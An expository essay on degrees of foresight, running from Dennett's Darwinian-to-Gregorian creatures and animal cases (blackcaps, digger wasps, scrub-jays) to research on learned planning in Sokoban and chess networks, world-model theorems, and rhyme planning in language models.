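The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to treat foresight as a matter of degree by sorting creatures according to how they test their options. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which selection tests by letting some of the creatures die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat those that bring rewards. Popperian creatures try actions in an internal model first, and so, in the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, let their hypotheses die in their stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, especially words.

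In this scheme, the warming bacterium is Darwinian, the payoff agent at the fork is Skinnerian, the agent that predicts which room each path leads to is Popperian, and the woman who relies on a weather forecast is Gregorian. The kinds differ in the consequences of a mistake. Suppose one of four unfamiliar paths ends in a fatal drop. If each animal inherits a random preference for one path, a quarter of them die. Skinnerian learning cannot protect an animal from a fatal first try. A Popperian creature that predicts the drop can take another path.

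*Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge* offers some support for treating the differences as gradual, arguing that the ability to represent things grows out of practical activity and the anticipation that goes with it. If so, we should expect intermediate cases between a fixed reaction and an imagined future, but finding them would not settle which ones to call "foresight". Someone could accept all of Dennett's grades and still reserve the word for Popperian creatures, because these creatures can avoid a bad outcome that neither they nor their ancestors have ever met.

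The grades also do not sort systems neatly. A Dyna agent tests actions in an internal model while it practises, like a Popperian creature, but usually chooses by comparing stored values, like a Skinnerian one. Thale cress seems to be Darwinian, since it inherits its way of dividing starch by the time left until dawn, but its clock gives it a running estimate of when dawn will come, which the bacterium does not have. We therefore cannot rely on the order of the grades to judge how much foresight every system has.

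### Who owns the anticipation

If the bacterium's preparation is a kind of foresight, we can ask whose it is. The cell that prepares has never met the pattern that makes preparing worthwhile. Its ancestors did, but most of them are gone. In a designed system, the foresight often belongs to the designer. An engineer who makes a roof window close in humid air has foreseen the rain, but no one planned the bacterium's link between cue and response.

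Chrisley requires that a system's anticipations be part of that system and have causal effects in it, so an onlooker cannot make a stone an anticipatory system by describing it as one. The link from heat to genes is inside the cell and changes what the cell does. If it is an anticipation at all, it belongs to the cell, even though selection produced it.

Dennett used the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons that explain a behaviour without anyone having them in mind. His example was the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason to do this, since the chick will then get all the food, but neither the chick nor natural selection has ever had that reason in mind. Similarly, the bacterium has a good reason to turn down its genes for breathing oxygen. That reason explains why the link spread, although no cell represents the reason. This suggests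 that the cell anticipates without anyone having the reason in mind. Opponents of the broad view can accept this, since they think foresight requires the individual to represent the reason.

When cue and outcome fall in different generations, the anticipation plausibly belongs to the lineage. This was the case for the cyanobacteria that survived ice better after several short days, since no single cell detected the whole run of short days and then met the cold. A lineage that inherits a record of day length meets Chrisley's condition, because the record is part of the lineage and affects what its later members do. This does not mean that the lineage looks ahead. If winters stopped following short days, the cells would keep preparing for cold until selection had removed enough of those that did.

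### Four test cases

Each definition has consequences that some of its supporters may not welcome. The table shows the results for four cases. The second column applies the first premise of the case against, and the last uses Dennett's terms without deciding where foresight begins.

| Case | Guided by its own representation of an absent future | Mental time travel | Information fits behaviour to the future | Dennett's grade |
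|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young bird's first migration | No | No | Yes | Darwinian |
| Digger wasp stocking a nest | Not shown | No | Yes | Mostly Darwinian |
| Machine that answers from a complete table | No | No | Yes, unless the definition restricts where the information came from | None fits well |
| Scrub-jay storing food for the morning | Yes, if it predicts tomorrow's shortage | Not shown | Yes | Popperian, if it predicts the shortage |

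### A young bird's first migration

Some blackcaps that breed in Germany fly southwest towards Africa for the winter, and others fly west to Britain. In 1992, Peter Berthold and colleagues reported that young birds they had bred in captivity from each group tried to head in the same direction as their parents, whatever surroundings they had grown up in. A blackcap's first journey can therefore suit a winter it has never experienced in a place it has never seen. Suddendorf and Corballis give the similar example of an animal that hoards food before its first winter, and put it down to instinct.

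Anyone who counts such a fit as foresight must say that the young bird has foresight about winter, although it has had no chance to learn that winter exists. Opponents have the easier case here, but they must accept that two birds making the same journey side by side may differ in whether they have foresight. In 1958, A. C. Perdeck reported that he had caught migrating starlings in the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. Young birds kept to their usual direction and ended up in the wrong region, while adults turned towards their usual wintering area. Adults probably use some memory of the destination, so their second journey could involve foresight even if their first did not. Dennett's scheme classifies the young birds easily, but an adult that remembers its destination need not have compared any alternatives, so experience alone does not make it Popperian.

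### The digger wasp

In a story Dean Wooldridge told in 1963, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check the nest. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks again. One experimenter moved it forty times, and she did the same thing each time. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter called such mechanical behaviour "sphexish".

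*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the account of a wasp that rechecks her burrow each time her prey is moved back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, and finds that the results were mixed from the start. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the check forty times, but wasps of the same species in another colony soon dragged the cricket straight in, some after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp of an American species on three days. She stopped checking after they had moved her prey four times on each of the first two days and seven times on the third. In a larger study in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the check every time, ten dragged the prey in sooner, five stopped looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

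Some repeated checks may also be useful. Keijzer reports that some wasps turn round inside the burrow to drag the prey in, and that parasites may make another inspection worthwhile. Brockmann thought putting the prey back in position kept it from getting stuck in the entrance.

The corrected story makes the wasp a weaker example of an animal without foresight. Repetition does not prove that she has no representation of what she is doing, since a careful person may also check twice. Breaking out of the loop does not prove that she has one either, since her tendency to check might weaken with repetition. More useful evidence comes from Gerard Baerends and his wife, who studied a digger wasp that looks after several nests at once. They found that one inspection of a nest could affect how much food she brought to it that day and even the next, so something other than the present cue is guiding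 her. She may be remembering how much food the nest held, which is a representation of the past, or predicting how much the larva will need.

Supporters of the broad view must accept that a *Sphex* wasp has foresight about offspring she never sees, since she seals the nest and leaves for good. She cannot learn from how her grubs fare, so selection must have fitted her provisioning to their needs. On Dennett's scale this makes her mostly Darwinian, although the Baerendses' wasps adjust their work to what they find. Opponents should stop citing the endless loop as proof that the wasp lacks foresight. They need an experiment that changes the larva's future needs without changing what the mother perceives at inspection.

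### A machine with a complete table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine gives whatever reply comes next in a stored conversation that matches the one so far. If each remark could have 1,000 sensible successors, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries for conversations of ten remarks, so nobody could build it. Block argued that the machine could converse just like an intelligent person and still have no intelligence of its own.

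Suppose a machine looks up its replies in a table. Someone tells it that she is going hiking tomorrow and that rain is forecast, and it advises her to pack a waterproof jacket. If she adds that she will be indoors instead, it tells her not to bother. The machine could pass a verbal revaluation test like this because the table already contains the right reply to each version of the conversation. It has only a policy, which takes the whole conversation as input.

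Opponents of the broad view can deny that the machine has foresight, but they must then accept that performing well in a conversation is not enough to prove foresight. Suddendorf and Corballis's conditions would exclude the machine because its replies were built in, which no one could tell from the conversation alone. The machine also shows why Chrisley requires predictions to play a causal role. If the programmers had stored a prediction, such as "she will get wet", beside every reply, but the machine never used these predictions, none of them would be the machine's anticipation, even though some would be correct.

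By the broad view's definition, the machine has foresight, because its advice fits tomorrow's rain as a result of information in its table. Supporters of this view could deny that by saying that the information came from the programmers, so the foresight is theirs. But the bacterium did not gather its information either, so supporters would have to explain why information inherited from ancestors counts when information from programmers does not. Perhaps the difference is that the cell belongs to the lineage whose past successes shaped it.

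Block's machine fits none of Dennett's grades well. It tries nothing out, and selection did not shape it, so any testing took place in its programmers' heads. Block claims that behaviour alone does not settle what is going on inside, so he needs the machine to be possible only in principle, though one might still distrust our intuitions about a machine that could not exist in practice.

### Jays that store food for the morning

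Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later. They also hide stones, so the urge to store is not itself a sign of planning, but the birds know a good deal about what they have hidden. In a 1999 experiment, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays store three peanuts and three dog kibbles in each of two trays. The birds then took back the peanuts from one tray and the kibbles from the other. If we count each storing and each recovery as one pairing of tray and food, the first tray had six pairings with peanuts but should have held only kibbles. The second had three pairings with peanuts and should still have held them. The experimenters fed some jays kibble until they wanted it less. If these birds had relied on a simple association between trays and food, they would have gone to the first tray. Instead, they searched mainly in the second, on the side where the peanuts should have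 been.

This shows that jays expect particular food from a search they are about to make, but not that they can prepare for the next day. In 2007, Clayton and colleagues reported two experiments that tested this. In the first, the birds learned that they would be hungry in the morning in a certain compartment of their cage. When they could store food, they put more of it there than in a compartment where they would get breakfast. In the second, each compartment provided a different food. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that the jays buried peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment.

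A simple explanation of the first result is that a place where a jay has been hungry might make it feel hungry again, and hungry jays store more. This would not explain the second result, since the birds got breakfast in both compartments. The Compensatory Caching Hypothesis, which would explain both results, holds that birds learn to store more of a food in places where they have found less of it before. If peanuts appeared on five of the last six mornings in one compartment and on one in the other, a jay following this rule would put more peanuts in the second without thinking about the next morning. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) compared this hypothesis with future planning in Eurasian jays, a different species, in a situation where the two predicted different patterns. Neither fitted well, because the birds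 spread their food fairly evenly.

Other results are also unsettled. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* cites evidence that Eurasian jays can overcome a present desire to plan for a future need, but notes that later work did not replicate findings on how these birds protect their stores. A review of scrub-jay research, *The role of prospective cognition in food caching and recovery*, concludes that scrub-jays are capable of a form of mental time travel into the future. The argument that people are special has softened a little. Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), a review of a book by Suddendorf, Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, says that other animals can't travel mentally in time, "at least, not to the degree that we humans do it".

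People who don't count implicit anticipation as foresight must say that scrub-jays have foresight if they store peanuts because they predict tomorrow's shortage, but not if they store the same peanuts in the same place by following the compensatory rule. The storing behavior alone doesn't show which mechanism the birds use.

Suddendorf and Corballis can remain unconvinced for longer, because storing food is part of a jay's inborn behaviour and they want evidence from several kinds of problem. By their standard, a species that planned well for food and nothing else would never qualify as having foresight. Supporters of the broad view do not need more experiments, because the jays' behaviour suits the next morning under either hypothesis. They must accept, however, that Clayton and Amodio's question is about which kind of foresight jays have, not whether they have it.

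The planning hypothesis fits Dennett's grades well, since a jay that chooses where to store food by comparing what each place will lack tomorrow is Popperian. The compensatory rule is harder to place. The jay learns how much food each compartment offers, so it isn't purely Darwinian, but unlike a Skinnerian creature, it doesn't need rewards for storing peanuts in the right place to strengthen the habit. An inborn rule that takes learned quantities as its input falls between the two.

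## Anticipation in reinforcement-learning agents and game-playing networks

Researchers cannot yet look inside a jay to find out whether it predicts tomorrow's shortage or follows a compensatory rule. Artificial agents are easier to study because researchers know how they were built and trained, and can record and alter every number inside them.

### What different designs compute when they act

An agent that keeps only a policy after training anticipates implicitly, even if the training took millions of games. A value learner has payoff anticipation. A chess program that searches has state anticipation, because it works out the positions that would follow each candidate move and the possible replies, then picks the move with the best prospects.

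MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules, as a chess program can be. To choose a move, it applies Monte Carlo tree search to that model, which mostly explores the lines of play that look best so far. DeepMind trained the model to predict rewards, likely moves and the values of positions, but not the appearance of the board. Its states are lists of numbers that need not match any board a person would recognise. They are still predicted states, because the program steps from one to the next and chooses its move based on the results.

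Agents in the Dreamer family also learn a model. Like Dyna, they use state anticipation for training, by training a policy on sequences that the model generates. When they act, they follow the policy without using the model to try out alternatives, so they are closer to an agent that has only a policy. The usual label, "world model", doesn't distinguish between using a model for training and using it to choose actions. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people have applied the term to predictive models of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

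An agent's design also only partly shows what the agent does. Even if its designers leave out a model of the environment, training may produce something like one inside the network.

### Signs of planning in Sokoban

The best evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network whose layers preserve the board's spatial layout. In the version that later researchers studied, each square has 32 numbers in each of three layers, and the network runs through all three layers three times, called ticks, before every move. It learns from rewards by an actor-critic method, without being given a model or a search procedure,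 so by design it should anticipate implicitly.

The network nevertheless behaved as if it planned. It rivalled programs with built-in planning, and its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first view of the puzzle ten times before playing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and found that extra time began to help within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. These results suggest planning, but a network might also use the extra time to judge the present board better, without considering later ones.

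### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a particular piece of information. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict two things about each square of a Sokoban board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers let the agent play 3,000 episodes, labelled the squares according to what it had done, and trained the probes to predict these labels from the network's activity at each earlier moment.

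For each answer k, the probe computes a score from the square's 32 numbers, g₁ to g₃₂:

score for k = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₂g₃₂

Each answer has its own weights w, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. The probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights and takes input from one square, so it could hardly compute a route itself.

Sokoban involves no chance, so if the agent always plays the same way, the present board determines its future pushes. A large enough classifier could therefore predict them from a picture of the board by learning to play like the agent, which would reveal nothing about how the agent works internally. As a control, Bush and colleagues compared probes trained on the network's activity with probes of the same kind trained on the raw board. On 1,000 new episodes, the probes trained on the network's activity did far better. Letting the probes see a 3 × 3 patch of squares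 helped the raw-board probes considerably but barely helped the others, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

Even when a probe predicts a network's next action perfectly, it doesn't show how the network uses the information. Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, trained a network to steer a simulated robot around a figure of eight, turning left and right alternately at the same junction. Two simple classifiers could predict the next turn perfectly from the network's internal state, but did no better than chance from the robot's sensor readings. The state began to indicate the next turn only a few dozen steps after the previous one, in a loop of about 350 steps. Yet the network could only alternate, and it took a second version, trained with an extra input for "left" or "right",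 to follow other sequences. The first network's state probably works much like a circadian clock, marking a position in a cycle from which the next turn can be predicted, without the network ever comparing the two turns.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the Sokoban agent used the information by editing its activations. Adding a probe's weights for "never" to the 32 activations at a square raises the probe's score for "never" by the sum of the squared weights. This need not affect the agent's behaviour, because the network has no access to the probe. If the behaviour does change in the way the label implies, the network must be using something close to what the probe detected.

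The researchers built levels that offered a short route and a long one, either for the agent itself or for a box. They made 25 levels of each type and turned these into 200 by reflection and rotation. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

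| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied between random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The comparison is clearest for the box's path in the third layer, because random edits almost never worked there.

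The researchers kept editing the short route at every step, and in their examples the whole decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. This suggests that the edits did more than force a first step after which the long route was the natural one. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

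Such an edit would probably also redirect the figure-of-eight robot, because its internal state controls its turns. To show planning, researchers also need evidence that the agent considers a route and can reject it. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the decoded plan first follows an obvious but impossible route and then changes to a longer one that works. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

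### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the agent's plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of values covering the board. In many channels, a high value at a square means the agent will move or push a box in one particular direction from there. The researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding parts of the plan.

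Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on its plan channels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current view. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of plan channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3%. Direct edits to the box channels produced the intended move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

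The network forms plans through several mechanisms in its weights. Some weights mark a first step beside each box and target. Others extend a marked path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same mechanisms. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 also enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

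These weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model, although the network was never trained to predict the next board. They also meet the main condition for a runnable model, at least for single boxes, because the network extends a path from a square that the box has not reached yet. However, it extends only a path, and the analysis does not show it building a complete future board. The network also does not seem to add up the reward for each path. Every step in training reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the values along a path do not fall with its length. The network usually selects a short path because its two ends meet sooner.

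The DRC therefore has a form of state anticipation that its designers did not build in. It is unclear how far this extends to other agents. The DRC's layout matches the Sokoban board square for square, which probably makes paths easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

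### Chess

In *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues looked for something similar in a stronger player, Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with search, but they studied the network alone and found signs that it represents future moves when choosing the present one. Unlike in Sokoban, a useful prediction in chess has to account for an opponent's reply. Bush and colleagues point out, however, that the chess study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network could represent the likely continuation of one strong move without comparing it with the continuations of other moves.

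### A theorem about general agents

Studies of this kind examine one network at a time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that do not change. The agent must always see which state it is in and be able to get from any state to any other. Sokoban violates the second condition because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The agent takes a goal as part of its input and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every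 goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

From such an agent's choices, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is too loose to be useful, and about 0.075 at depth 101. Competence at longer goals therefore implies a more accurate model.

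In the proof, an experimenter asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.7. The agent has to push the door ten times and bet either that it will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. It must commit to a bet with its first action, for example by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than". If r is 6, the chances are 0.35 for "at most" and 0.65 for "more than", so a perfect agent turns right. If r is 7, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it turns left. From this switch, the experimenter can infer without watching the door that its probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range. The experimenter can repeat this for every state and action to reconstruct the whole transition model.

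An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only when the two bets have similar chances of success. With a δ of 0.2, it may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. At r = 7 the worse bet is only 62% as likely, so the agent still has to turn left.

None of this applies to a short-sighted agent, one whose goals all concern the very next state. If its goal is to get through one of two doors on its next step, it needs to know only which door is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices need not provide any useful information about the size of any transition probability. The agent needs only a policy that lists the better action for each goal.

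They also tested their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Extensions and limits from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment. An agent that randomises must still encode its environment if δ is below one half, but the model that an outsider can recover is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good only at a much smaller set of goals, those that offer a choice between two sequences.

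Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if an imperfect agent's action depends only on its present state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which the agent does worse than that rate allows. They therefore certify one transition at a time. For a transition that passes their test, the error in the recovered probability is at most

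1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n now counts attempts at the transition. For a perfect agent and ten pushes of the door, this gives about 0.045, or half the width of the range in the example. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it. It can confirm that an agent has part of the environment right, but someone who does not know the environment could not use it to certify anything. Outside the certified transitions, Lu and colleagues prove, any model that an outsider builds from the agent's behaviour will differ from reality.

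### Extracting a model and running one

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a model. This makes such agents state anticipators if they run the model themselves. The earlier agent, which turns right when r is 6 or less and left when it is 7 or more, could do this by storing only a threshold for the door, the number 7. The experimenter can convert the threshold into a probability, combine it with those for other doors, and run the result as a model, but the agent may do none of this. Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

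An extreme case is an agent that looks up the right action for every goal and history in a complete table, like Block's conversation machine. It would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could extract an accurate model from it, but its anticipation would be implicit because it never predicts a state. The theorem is still informative about such a table, because filling it in correctly requires information equivalent to a model.

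Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that any successful controller must model what it controls. They object that any deterministic policy counts as a model under the theorem, even one that always takes the same action. Their own theorem avoids this mistake because the recovered model does predict the environment. But like the older result, it does not show what happens inside the controller.

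The best argument for an internal model is that no real agent could store an answer for every goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handles goals it has never met must therefore hold its knowledge in a more compact form. A runnable model is an obvious candidate, but not the only one, as the stored threshold for a single door shows. An agent might also run a good model but search it poorly, so bad choices do not show that it lacks one. Deciding whether a particular agent runs a model therefore requires examining its internals, as researchers did with the Sokoban network when they changed its plans and traced the weights that extend them.

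### Training compared with selection

Training resembles natural selection in that both leave a system with a record of which events followed which in the past. A trained network pushes a box in a certain direction because similar pushes led to reward during training, much as *E. coli* inherited its response to warmth because that response benefited its ancestors.

Unlike selection, training corrects the same network after each mistake. Even a mistake that would have killed an animal only reduces the network's reward.

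Engineers often freeze a network's weights after training, which makes the network more like the cell. If someone changed Sokoban so that a pushed box slid two squares, a frozen DRC's weights would still extend each path by one square, however often the box overshot. Only retraining would correct them, just as only mutation and selection removed the maltose response from bacteria that no longer encountered maltose. An agent that kept learning during use could correct its weights after repeated errors, as a dog stops salivating at a bell that is no longer followed by food.

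A network with frozen weights can still respond to a change in its circumstances that its training prepared it for, even if it meets that particular change for the first time. The DRC's activity changes from tick to tick, and Bush and colleagues show examples of it changing its plan when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level. It can do this because the walls are part of its input and the weights that handle walls are still correct. If its designers had trained it on many versions of the game, some with sliding boxes and some without, its activity might also track which version it was playing, and it could then adapt to sliding boxes with no change to its weights.

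## Anticipation in language models

Like the Sokoban network, a language model usually runs with frozen weights, and its designers gave it no planning procedure. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in the text. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities forecast only one token ahead, and a system that only forecasts, like Butz's weather station, predicts without anticipating. The model may also prepare internally for later tokens, but its probabilities for the next token don't show whether it does.

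### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers then update. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the lists from earlier positions. Computation at token 5 can therefore help predict both token 6 and token 30.

Researchers had found that a language model's activity at a single position partly predicts later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the next token but useful later. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also help at later positions.

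"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests for pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one token because it will help at later ones, by changing how the model is trained. Normally, an error at token 30 adjusts the weights partly through what those weights did at token 5, which encourages the model to prepare. In "myopic" training, the error adjusts the weights only through the computation at token 30, and the activations from earlier tokens are treated as fixed. A myopic model can still use those activations, but training never shapes them for later use. The difference in performance between the normal and myopic models measures how much pre-caching helps.

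Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should matter. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and a coin flip. On tails it had to output x, and on heads the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Such a small network can easily compute each sine as its number arrives, but has difficulty computing ten at once. When heads came up 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero gave an error of 1.26. The ordinary model prepared even when heads came up only 1% of the time, so that each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

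The difference was much smaller on real text. The researchers trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The last column shows each loss converted back into a typical probability.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
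|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept all but 0.12 of that improvement. It beat the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its capacity to the next token, but fell behind as the passage grew. This suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit a model of GPT-2's size gets from earlier text.

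The difference grew with model size in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started from versions already trained in the ordinary way, because they had too little text to train the larger ones from scratch. Their comparison therefore reflects both what a myopic model can learn and how quickly it loses what it learned in ordinary training.

Neither hypothesis corresponds exactly to explicit or implicit anticipation. A network that computes sin(10x) as soon as x arrives is pre-caching, but it represents only a number it has already received, not anything about the future. This is implicit anticipation, like *E. coli* making maltose proteins when it meets lactose. A breadcrumb can be explicit anticipation. To choose between "a" and "an", a model may need to represent the noun that will follow. That representation helps predict the next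 token, so myopic training would not discourage it, and it is still available when the model has to predict the noun. Measuring loss can't reveal such a representation, so researchers have to look inside the model.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the company released in October 2024. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise this line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end, but it might instead have begun with a rhyme and written towards it.

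"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The study used a second network, trained to imitate Haiku's activity with 30 million features, to trace what contributed to "rabbit". Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sound or a word. Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that are usually active before comparisons.

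The researchers then edited these features in Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the words leading up to the ending changed to suit "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" from another poem. This edit affected the ending only when they made it at the line break. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

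The inserted feature overrode the rhyme that the model would normally have followed, since "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". These edits show that activity at the line break can control both the ending and the words before it, but they are weaker evidence of how the model usually picks an ending. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of that, because the model then used another candidate of its own.

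Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though they call their evidence for planning compelling. Either their tool missed some features or the model does not always plan. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

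Haiku's representation of "rabbit" is explicit anticipation, because it stands for a word not yet written and guides the choice of words leading up to it. It is closest to state anticipation with a goal. The study does not show Haiku working out the whole line that each candidate would require and comparing the results, so it is not evidence of look-ahead like a chess program's search.

### Tests on other models

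*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and must also shape the preceding words so that the word fits (backward planning). Decoding a later token is not enough, because a probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

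Five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", to fit "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. The largest model had features for "accountant" that raised the probability of "an", and switching them off made errors more likely. When models chose wrongly, making such features five times stronger often corrected the choice. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but did not use that number to choose the verb before it, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

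Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but the ending seemed to have little effect on how it wrote most of the second line. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first. Replacing the features for that sound with those for another made the larger models rhyme with the new sound in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

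To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without the replacement, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from both sets of lines, so the altered lines did not lead up to it any better than the originals. The larger models, however, sometimes prepared for short phrases such as "in the night".

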